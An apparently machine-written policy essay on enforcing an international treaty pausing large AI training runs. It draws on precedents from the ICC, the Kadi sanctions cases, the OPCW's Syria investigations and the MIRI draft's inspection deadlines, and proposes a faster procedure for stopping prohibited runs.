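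A developer might respond to strict laws by moving abroad. Oscar Pearce calls this the "Lax AI Regulation Loophole" in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*. A company could do forbidden work in one country and profit from it in another, and no single regulator can review what the company does in every country.

States could close much of this loophole without a new court. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to apply its criminal law to its own nationals anywhere in the world. The MIRI draft covers work split between countries. In an example from Scher and colleagues, a company in one country has an employee in a second who operates chips in a third. All three states would have to stop the part of the work that falls to them.

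Parties could also keep the resulting model off their markets or order the company to delete it. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete models trained on its users' pictures, after accusing it of misleading them. Deletion takes away what the company gained, which a fine may not. The highest fine under the EU's AI Act is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and a company that expected to earn far more from superintelligence might be willing to pay that.

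### The International Criminal Court as a model

These measures fail if the host government protects the developer. For that case, Pearce recommends studying the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which he sees as the leading example of an international body that enforces duties on someone other than a state. The ICC tries people for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression under its founding treaty, the Rome Statute of 1998. Pearce does not expect governments to send AI developers there.

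The ICC takes a case only if the states concerned are unwilling or unable to deal with it genuinely, a principle called complementarity. Under a pause treaty with the same rule, Canada would have the first chance to prosecute the Toronto company, and an international prosecutor could step in if Canada shielded it. Most cases would then be handled near the evidence, and governments that wanted to keep control of a case would have a reason to act. But arguments about whether a national investigation is genuine can last for months, so an AI tribunal would need the power to stop a training run while it decided.

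Part 9 of the Rome Statute obliges members to arrest suspects, collect evidence and freeze assets for the court. Pearce argues that AI cases would need similar duties because the data centre, the developers and the company may all be in different countries. Members of the court do not always comply. When Vladimir Putin visited Mongolia in September 2024, Mongolia ignored the court's warrant for his arrest. The judges found Mongolia in breach and referred the matter to the assembly of member states, which can do little beyond criticising the country.

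Regional bias, which Pearce mentions only in passing, may be the most important warning for a pause. According to The Week's *The war on the ICC*, all 15 of the court's convictions in nearly 20 years have been of Africans. This is partly because several African governments asked it to investigate conflicts on their own territory. But the UN Security Council has referred only Sudan and Libya to the court, and Russia and China vetoed a referral of Syria in 2014. An AI tribunal would face the same complaint of bias if it tried developers from Brazil and India while the United States and China dealt with their own laboratories.

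### Companies, great powers and the American sanctions

The ICC cannot try companies. American judges at Nuremberg convicted executives of the chemical company IG Farben but not the company itself. Negotiators could allow companies to be tried under an AI treaty, since at least one international criminal court has punished a company. In 2016 the Special Tribunal for Lebanon fined a newspaper company for contempt.

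Reaching the great powers would be harder. The United States, China and Russia are not ICC members, though the court can try their nationals for crimes committed on a member's territory. The United States objects that it never consented to the court's jurisdiction. The international lawyer Marc Weller answers in *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that any state may try foreigners for atrocities committed anywhere, so states may also exercise that power jointly through a court.

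This argument applies only partly to AI. Canada could ban anyone from conducting large training runs on its territory and let a tribunal hear those cases. But international law does not let every state prosecute a foreigner for training a model abroad. The tribunal would have no jurisdiction over an American who did so in Texas unless the United States joined.

The United States has also shown how much it can damage a court it opposes. On 9 October 2026 it extended its sanctions from individual ICC officials to the court itself, according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). Americans may now deal with the court only under exemptions or licences, and the broadest licence expires on 7 April 2027, according to National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself*. The US government wants the court to give up jurisdiction over the nationals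 of non-members. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) objects that US demands would in effect let the Trump administration decide whom the court can prosecute.

When the 125 members met on 30 November, they had no concrete proposal to amend the Rome Statute, diplomats told Reuters (Arab News' *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*). An amendment needs the approval of two thirds of the members and then ratification. Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* estimates that a vote could come in December 2027 at the earliest. Meanwhile the court has replaced Microsoft products with open-source software, paid staff part of their salaries in advance and begun looking for a way to bank without American help.

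An AI tribunal would be even more vulnerable if it relied on the cloud services and models of the companies it was judging. It would need its own computers, financial reserves and a bank that could withstand American or Chinese pressure. These would help it stay open, but they would not force a superpower to surrender a defendant.

### Could building superintelligence be a crime against humanity?

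The MIRI draft suggests prosecuting the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The current definition of that crime requires acts such as murder or enslavement, committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. Training a model is not such an attack, so ICC members would have to add a new crime. The new crime would not cover acts committed by the nationals, or on the territory, of any member that did not accept it.

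The Rome Statute also forbids retroactive punishment. At Nuremberg, defendants complained that the victors had invented the crime of waging aggressive war afterwards, and the judges replied that letting them go unpunished would be more unjust. The ICC could not give that answer, because Articles 22 and 24 limit it to conduct that was already a crime under the statute. Prosecutors could not charge a researcher for having helped to build today's models, only for continuing such work after the new law took effect.

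Intent would be the hardest element to prove. Under Article 30, a defendant must normally have meant to cause the harm or known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. The court's judges have held that knowingly taking a risk is not enough. A laboratory head who thought superintelligence had a 20% chance of killing everyone would be taking such a risk, but would not know that anyone would die. Similarly, the Dutch judges acquitted van Anraat of complicity in genocide because prosecutors had not proved that he knew of his customers' genocidal intent.

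If the new crime required an intention to harm humanity, it would therefore cover almost nobody, but if it required only an intention to build superintelligence, it would put people who hoped to cure cancer in the same category as those who organise massacres. Nor could the court rely on the draft's presumption that any unauthorised run above the limit aims at superintelligence, because the Rome Statute bars judges from making a defendant disprove guilt.

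An ordinary offence of knowingly training above the limit without a permit would be much easier to apply. Prosecutors could prove it from chip records and messages, and the court would not have to predict a global catastrophe. The treaty could require each party to prosecute suspects or extradite them, the same duty that Belgium enforced against Senegal over Hissène Habré.

### Yassin Kadi's frozen assets

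Criminal trials are slow, so states would probably rely more on sanctions against named people and companies. In October 2001, a committee of the UN Security Council listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of Osama bin Laden. Every UN member had to freeze his assets, and the EU did so on 19 October. Nobody warned Kadi or showed him the evidence. He could ask a government to take up his case, but any of the committee's fifteen members could block his removal from the list.

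Kadi sued in the EU's courts, and in 2005 the lower court dismissed his claim. It reasoned that the Security Council's decisions override other treaties, so it could test them only against peremptory norms, and it found that they violated none.

The European Court of Justice reversed that judgment on 3 September 2008. According to the court's press release, *The Court Annuls the Council Regulation* (2008), EU judges may review EU measures that carry out Security Council resolutions. The court held that even UN obligations could not displace fundamental rights within the EU's legal order, though it did not rule on the resolution itself. It found that the EU had violated Kadi's rights to a hearing, to judicial review and to property. The EU could freeze his money without warning him, because a warning would have given him time to move it, but it should have given him reasons soon afterwards.

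The judges left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure. The European Commission obtained a summary of reasons from the UN committee, invited Kadi's comments and relisted him that November. He sued again, and the lower court annulled the new listing in 2010. The EU's highest court upheld the annulment in July 2013. It found that most of the allegations were specific enough for Kadi to answer, but that neither the EU nor the UN had produced evidence to support them. One allegation, about companies in Albania, was too vague because it did not name the companies.

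The court also held that a government may have good reasons to hide intelligence from a listed person, but that judges must be able to examine those reasons. If the authorities withhold the evidence from the judges too, the judges must decide the case without it.

These rights also protect less sympathetic people. In *Othman v European Council* (2009), the lower court, the Court of First Instance, applied the 2008 ruling to Omar Othman, the radical preacher known as Abu Qatada. Britain warned that immediate annulment could do irreversible damage to the sanctions, but the court still annulled them as they applied to him because he had not had a proper chance to respond.

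### The UN Ombudsperson

The Security Council responded to some of the criticism in December 2009 by creating an Ombudsperson for its Al-Qaida list. A listed person can apply directly to the Ombudsperson to be removed. The Ombudsperson gathers information from governments, discusses it with the applicant and reports to the committee. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove someone has taken effect after 60 days unless the whole committee agrees to keep the listing or a member refers the case to the full Council. Inaction therefore leads to removal, much as it restored the sanctions on Iran.

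The UN removed Kadi from its list in October 2012 after this kind of review. The first Ombudsperson, the Canadian lawyer Kimberly Prost, had handled his case. She later became an ICC judge, and the United States imposed sanctions on her in August 2025. Four organisations challenged the US sanctions on ICC judges and others in an American court in August 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions 2 More International Criminal Court Officials* (2026).

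The Ombudsperson is not a court and cannot force governments to disclose intelligence, and an applicant may never learn what those governments said in private. The office also covers only the sanctions list for Al-Qaida and Islamic State. A person listed under the North Korean sanctions, for example, can usually only send a request for removal to an office that forwards it to governments. In 2013 the EU judges held that the UN's improved procedures still did not guarantee effective judicial protection.

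### Safeguards for freezing assets and seizing chips

Suppose inspectors under a pause treaty suspect a trader in Rotterdam of supplying chips to a secret training project. They want to freeze her accounts, seize 200 H100s and bar one of her engineers from AI work. Articles XI and XII of the MIRI draft allow only states to bring complaints and give the trader no appeal. The Kadi case suggests some rules that the parties should add.

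| Safeguard | What happened to Kadi | A rule for the trader |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | He learned of the freeze only afterwards | Freeze first, then tell her within two days |
| Reasons | He received a summary after seven years | Identify the chips, payments and customer within two weeks |
| Independent review | Governments controlled his removal from the list | A judge can lift the measures, which lapse after 30 days unless confirmed |
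| Compensation | The annulments did not pay for his losses | Pay for losses if the accusation was wrong |
| Narrow secrecy | Even the judges did not see evidence | Judges see all of it, and a cleared lawyer challenges it for her |

The deadlines are only suggestions, but the order of the steps matters. It is reasonable to act before a hearing, as long as the hearing follows quickly, because a court can return money and chips but cannot undo a finished training run whose weights have spread.

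Owners who have done nothing wrong need compensation too. Scher and colleagues note that the US Constitution would allow the government to take chips for a public purpose if it paid for them. At 2025 prices, the trader's 200 H100s would cost about $6 million. A university that had to switch off its chips because inspectors could not verify their use would have a similar claim.

Banning an engineer from AI work can end her career. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 gave former Soviet weapons scientists paid civilian work. Barred AI researchers should be offered similar work and have the right to challenge the ban before a judge.

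These protections would also make enforcement more reliable. ASML and Zeiss are both in the EU, whose judges have annulled sanctions even when the Security Council had ordered them. Judges would be less likely to annul a general ban on exporting chipmaking machines than a freeze on one trader's assets, because the ban would not accuse anyone of wrongdoing.

### Publishing forbidden research

Scher and colleagues cite American nuclear law as a precedent for the MIRI draft's ban on teaching and publishing prohibited research. Under that law, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out. The best-known test of the law was *United States v. Progressive* in 1979.

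*The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works by Howard Morland, who had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, banned publication while the case continued. He feared that a mistaken ruling for the magazine could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all". In September a newspaper in Madison printed another amateur's letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November. No higher court ruled on whether the secrecy law violated the constitutional right to free speech.

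Warren's order helps supporters of a pause because it shows that a judge may block publication if the possible harm is grave enough. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But Morland's article described one weapon whose destructive power nobody disputed. The MIRI draft covers any significant improvement in training general-purpose AI, and experts disagree about how dangerous that is. It could affect many people, since Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 attend the leading AI conferences. The technical body could also change which research is prohibited, so a lecturer might not know whether next month's class would be legal.

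A dispute over encryption is a closer parallel to AI. The United States long regulated encryption software as a weapon, and Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued for the right to publish a program he had written. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that computer code is speech, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999. The appeals court withdrew that decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

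Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights also permits limits on expression if the law defines them clearly and they are necessary for purposes such as national security. The United States is a party to the covenant, but China has signed it without ratifying it.

States could meet that test more easily by banning large experiments than by banning papers about them. They could limit suppression to details that would help someone evade the pause, such as working code for training a model across many small sites. A government should have to persuade a judge within days that publication would cause serious harm and that the information is not already public. Researchers should remain free to publish safety findings and argue that the training threshold is wrong. Many papers on more efficient training would still appear under such a rule, so the parties would have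 to lower the threshold sooner.

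## Chemical weapons in Syria: who establishes a breach, and how quickly

Every way of enforcing a pause, from a court order to a freeze on a trader's accounts, depends on somebody first establishing that a breach occurred. This has to happen quickly, because a prohibited training run might take only days. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which monitors the Chemical Weapons Convention, is a useful precedent because it investigated Syria, a member state that denied responsibility for chemical attacks. Its first report naming a culprit came three years after the attacks it covered.

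### Facts without blame

Syria joined the convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It gave up a declared stockpile of about 1,300 tons, but chemical attacks continued, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Investigation Confirms Syria Responsible for Three Chemical Attacks in 2017*. In April 2014 the OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission, which could say whether someone had used a chemical weapon but not who had done so. That limit probably made it easier for Syria to cooperate, since the government could accept a finding that someone had used chlorine and still blame the rebels.

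In August 2015 the UN Security Council unanimously created a joint UN-OPCW mechanism to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The mechanism blamed Islamic State for two mustard gas attacks, and the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and a sarin attack that killed around 100 people in Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused* records that the mechanism was "confident" that Syria was responsible for the sarin attack. Chemists had linked the sarin to an ingredient from Syria's stockpile.

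Russia objected that the investigators had never visited Khan Shaykhun and relied on samples other people had collected. The criticism was partly fair, because inspectors can vouch best for samples they take themselves. But the town was in rebel territory during a war, and the investigators considered a visit too dangerous. Russia vetoed an extension of the mechanism's mandate on 24 October 2017, two days before the mechanism reported on Khan Shaykhun. In November it vetoed two more attempts to extend the mandate, and the mechanism closed.

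### The vote to name attackers

Britain and its allies then turned to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. On 27 June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. The new Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019 (OPCW, 2020). It examined incidents where the Fact-Finding Mission had already found use or probable use of chemical weapons (OPCW, *IIT Coordinator's Remarks on the First Report*, 2020).

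On 8 April 2020 the team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Aircraft had dropped sarin twice and chlorine once, on a hospital. The attacks affected more than 100 people, according to Atalayar. In July the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons involved and the rest of its chemical arsenal, but Syria did not do so. According to Syria Direct, a second report, on a chlorine attack in Saraqeb, came out days before OPCW members next met.

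On 21 April 2021, the OPCW's member states suspended Syria's rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Votes to Suspend Syria's Rights*. Syria could no longer vote, stand for election or hold office in the organisation. Quinn and Masterson (2021) write in *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* that the OPCW had never done this to a member before. The convention does not allow the OPCW to expel a member.

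Russia told the Security Council that the suspension violated the convention and a long practice of deciding by consensus, according to United Nations meeting coverage. A document circulated at the United Nations (2020) had already accused Western countries of violating the same principle by imposing the investigation team. The consensus argument is weak because, under the convention, members should seek consensus but two thirds of those voting can decide if it is not reached within 24 hours, and 85% of those voting supported the suspension.

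Russia had a better argument about the organisation's powers, because no article of the convention expressly lets the organisation name an attacker. Supporters relied on the members' general power to oversee compliance, and on an annex that tells inspectors to report any information that might identify a weapon's origin. A pause treaty could avoid this dispute by stating that its inspectors may say who broke the limit.

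The suspension kept Syria off the body that judges compliance, as Just Security's *The Eroding Norms Against Chemical Weapons Use* explains, but it did not make President Assad reveal his remaining weapons. Rebels overthrew him in December 2024, and the new government opened undeclared sites to inspectors, who had found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets by May 2026. Assad's government had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW suspected there were about 100 more, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). On 9 July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus. Qatar had proposed the decision, with 66 other states as co-sponsors according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*.

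### How much proof, and how soon

The OPCW investigation team's standard of proof was "reasonable grounds to believe", which UN inquiries often use. The International Criminal Court uses the same words for what prosecutors need to get an arrest warrant. Sending a suspect to trial requires "substantial grounds", and a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The OPCW's standard was therefore lower than the standard for a criminal conviction, yet its investigations still took years. The investigation of the chlorine attack that killed 43 people in Douma on 7 April 2018 is an example.

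| What happened | Time after the attack |
|---|---|
| The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites | One week |
| Inspectors reached the scene | Two weeks |
| The OPCW found that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine | Eleven months |
| The OPCW blamed the Syrian air force | Four years and nine months |

Part of the delay was political, because the OPCW had no power to name an attacker until June 2018. Syria also repeatedly refused to cooperate with the investigation team.

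Two former inspectors disputed the Douma findings, and Russia publicised their objections. The OPCW's director-general replied that the team had done most of its analysis after the two had stopped working on the investigation. A technical body for AI should expect similar disputes, and publishing dissenting views alongside its findings would make it look less like it was hiding something.

### The inspection nobody has requested

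The Chemical Weapons Convention's drafters had foreseen the need for speed. Under Article IX, any party can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country, and must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival. Only a three-quarters majority of the Executive Council can stop an inspection, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

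No party had ever requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). No one had used the convention's separate procedure for investigating alleged attacks either. Members sent specially arranged missions to Syria instead. After Douma, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) called a challenge inspection "uncharted territory". In October 2025 the OPCW's director-general reminded members that its staff "cannot initiate any investigation" on their own (OPCW, 2025).

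Governments probably hesitate because an accusation is a serious diplomatic step and may expose intelligence sources. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed and the suspect looks innocent. The suspect may also demand an inspection in return.

New START, the expired nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, avoided much of this by letting each side carry out 18 inspections a year without making an accusation. They carried out more than 300 before the pandemic interrupted them in 2020. The MIRI draft permits up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, but each one requires the Executive Council's consent and credible information about dangerous activity. A pause treaty could let every party choose a few sites each year without giving a reason, so that a visit to a suspicious site would attract less attention.

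Advance preparations are also necessary, because a rule that inspectors must get in within 24 hours has little effect if they are still waiting for visas. By May 2025, 20 of the OPCW's 193 members had given no usable information about visas for inspectors, and 51 had not named an airport or other point of entry.

### Iraq in 2003

Governments that distrust inspectors can rely on their own intelligence, as the United States and Britain did before invading Iraq. On 5 February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The claim rested largely on an Iraqi defector known as Curveball, who later admitted making it up. On 7 March the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that documents about uranium from Niger were not authentic and that his inspectors had found no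 sign of a revived nuclear programme.

Hans Blix, who led the chemical and biological inspections, said he needed months rather than years to resolve the remaining questions. The invasion began less than two weeks later. In 2004 an American-led survey concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991.

Independent inspectors would have been a better guide in Iraq, but in Syria, Assad's government hid chemical weapons from them for more than a decade while they were looking. An international body can therefore reduce the risk of acting on a false accusation without giving much assurance that a country has nothing to hide. A party to a pause treaty would worry about both false accusations and hidden violations. Article XII of the MIRI draft lets a party act alone on "credible evidence", and Powell thought he had roughly that kind of evidence about Iraq.

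### Courts that act before they know

Courts can move faster than the OPCW did by acting before they decide whether anyone broke the law. To obtain provisional measures from the International Court of Justice, a state must show that the court probably has jurisdiction, that the rights the state claims are plausible, and that there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm.

South Africa applied for such an order against Israel under the Genocide Convention on 29 December 2023. Four weeks later, on 26 January 2024, the court ordered Israel to take measures to prevent genocidal acts in Gaza, let in humanitarian aid and preserve evidence, but it did not order a ceasefire. It had not decided whether Israel was committing genocide, a question that takes years to answer. In The Gambia's case against Myanmar, the interim order took ten weeks and the final judgment took seven years.

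A case can also go ahead when a government refuses to take part. In September 2013 Russia seized the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Dutch-flagged Greenpeace ship, after a protest at an Arctic oil platform. The Netherlands asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea for an interim order on 21 October. Russia refused to take part, but 32 days after the request the tribunal ordered it to release the ship and the 30 people on board in return for a bond of €3.6 million. Russia freed the people under an amnesty within weeks but kept the ship until the following summer. Arbitrators ruled in August 2015 that the seizure had been unlawful.

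The fastest example shows that a quick court order may not be obeyed. On 2 March 1999 Germany asked the International Court of Justice to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen whom the authorities had never told of his right to contact his consulate. The judges issued an order the next day without a hearing. Arizona executed him that same day, after the US government had argued that such orders were not binding. In 2001 the court ruled that they are binding.

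A pause treaty could copy the low threshold for interim orders. A court would need only a plausible case that a prohibited training run was under way, and could order it stopped before deciding whether the developer was guilty. But an order that took a month would come too late for all but small clusters, and even one issued within a day would help only if the state obeyed it.

### Testing the draft's deadlines

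Scher and colleagues chose short deadlines, hoping that parties would wait for a ruling before taking protective action. Article XI requires an accused state to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Article X requires it to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Executive Council calling for a challenge inspection.

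Whether that is fast enough depends on the size of the cluster used for training. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If each chip achieves 40% of that speed in practice, 10,000 of them perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ in 250,000 seconds, or 2.9 days. A thousand chips would need 29 days, and 100,000 would need seven hours.

Suppose a company in South Korea starts a prohibited run on undeclared chips at 00:00 on Monday, and Japan complains at the same moment. The table shows how much of the limit the company would have used by each deadline.

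| Deadline | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Midday Tuesday: South Korea acknowledges the complaint | 52% | 5% |
| End of Friday: South Korea clarifies the matter | 173% | 17% |
| End of Saturday: inspectors get in, if the Council agreed at once | 207% | 21% |

The larger cluster would cross the limit on Wednesday evening. These figures assume 16-bit arithmetic. 10,000 chips would need about 28 hours with the faster 8-bit arithmetic and higher efficiency that Scher and colleagues use in their cost estimates.

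Japan could save time by asking for an inspection immediately instead of waiting for South Korea's explanation. If the Executive Council agreed within minutes, inspectors could be inside by the end of Monday, with the run about a third complete. But the draft sets no deadline for the Council's decision. South Korea must also approve the inspectors. The technical body keeps lists of approved people, but the draft does not say what happens if South Korea rejects them all.

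Japan would be very unlikely to notice an undeclared cluster immediately. The cluster might operate for months before anyone became suspicious, and the Danish or Brazilian government might lack the satellites and spies to notice it at all.

Crossing the limit would not in itself cause a catastrophe, however, and the draft sets the limit low enough to give inspectors some time to react after a breach, at least until training methods improve. At 40% use, the 10,000 chips would take almost eight years to reach the 10²⁷ operations that went into a model like GPT-6 Astra. Inspectors would have much less time if the company was improving a powerful existing model, because the chips would reach the draft's limit for that, 10²³ operations, in seven hours.

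The draft is faster when the chips are in a declared data centre, because inspectors are already there and the technical body can pause a worrying run without waiting for a complaint. If that body cannot verify what the chips are doing, their owner must switch them off. The slow procedure matters mainly for hidden sites, where a deliberate cheat would train a model.

None of these deadlines would bind a superpower, because it could veto any inspection of its own data centres and any order to stop a run there. Copying the Chemical Weapons Convention's voting rule would not be enough to solve this. That rule excludes both the accuser and the accused, so if China suspected a data centre in Texas, nobody on the AI treaty's two-member Executive Council could vote. The Council would need more members, or somebody outside it would have to decide.

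### What inspectors could prove

The evidence of a prohibited training run would be chip records, network traffic, computer logs and the model itself, and the developer could delete much of it in minutes. An order to preserve logs should therefore come before almost anything else.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assesses the available methods on the assumption that a rich state is trying to cheat. Inspectors with access to a data centre could already count its chips and install cameras to check that none leave. They could also limit the speed of connections between groups of chips. Chips exchange far more data when training a model together than when answering users' questions, so slow connections can prevent a large training run while leaving existing models in service. Limiting connections needs only minor changes to existing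 technology and no access to the developer's code.

Proving what chips did last month is harder. A data centre could keep a register of its work, and inspectors could repeat a sample of the jobs to check it. They would then work out whether the unexplained chip time was enough for a prohibited run. At 40% use, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 694,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 90% of them to rule out one such run. If the run were spread over a year, that share would rise to more than 99%. Repeating the jobs would also require a computing centre that both sides trusted with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

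Power use alone is poor evidence of compliance, because a skilled cheat can make one kind of computing look like another. Chips that report their own location could help, but only if nobody can extract the secret key that identifies each chip. In their November 2025 draft, Scher and colleagues thought current chips probably had weaknesses that would let owners evade remote monitoring. Until engineers fix these weaknesses, inspectors must stay on site or the chips must be kept off.

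More recent research has added detail without removing these obstacles. In July 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways to check large AI projects, ranging from security features in chips to whistleblower programmes, but said many of the technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested. The October 2026 proposal for a hardwired pause also acknowledged that its verification tools were unfinished.

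Even perfect monitoring of known chips would not reveal an unregistered cluster. Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, particularly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. Whistleblowers may be the best source of information about a hidden project. Tests of a finished model can reveal dangerous abilities but cannot yet rule them out.

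### A faster sequence

A pause treaty could separate the urgent decision to stop a training run from the slower decision to punish a state. The table shows one way to do this, with suggested deadlines.

| Step | Who decides | Deadline | Proof required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical finding | Inspectors | 24 hours after a complaint | Signs of training that the operator cannot explain |
| Order to stop the run for 14 days | An independent panel | 24 hours later | Reasonable grounds to believe that a breach is under way |
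| Sanctions | A board of states, without the accuser or the accused | Before the order expires | Clear and convincing evidence |
| Review and compensation | A court | Within months | A full examination of the evidence |

In the South Korean example, the panel's order would arrive on Tuesday night, when the larger cluster had done 69% of the prohibited amount. If inspectors could not get in, the panel would have to rely on chip records, satellite images and intelligence from other governments. It could also count South Korea's refusal as evidence, provided the inspectors' request had been specific and reasonable.

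The panel would sometimes be wrong, because it would act on incomplete evidence. The harm from a mistake looks tolerable if the order is short. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s cost about $310 million, so if they last four years, leaving them idle for two weeks wastes about $3 million of their value. The company would also lose business, and a hospital that used the data centre might suffer more than the company. The panel could reduce that harm by slowing the connections between chips instead of turning the chips off. The treaty should also prevent the panel from renewing an order indefinitely on the same evidence.

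A state might ignore the order, as the United States did in LaGrand's case, but the other parties could then easily prove a breach. They would know whether South Korea had obeyed the panel, even if they could not be sure that it had allowed a secret training run. They could take countermeasures for that refusal while the investigation continued.

When governments decide on sanctions, allies protect each other, but a panel of three or five experts would have no authority to commit a coalition to an embargo. Requiring a two-thirds majority on the board would at least prevent a single ally from blocking a decision. Judicial review would come too late to spare a company a couple of weeks of harm, but the prospect of it would give inspectors and governments a reason to keep proper records.

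The United States and China would find the panel hardest to accept, because it could stop a training run in either country without that government's consent. They might agree if each could appoint one of the panel's five members and other states chose the other three. China would risk an order against its own laboratory, but it would gain a way to stop a suspected American training run within two days.
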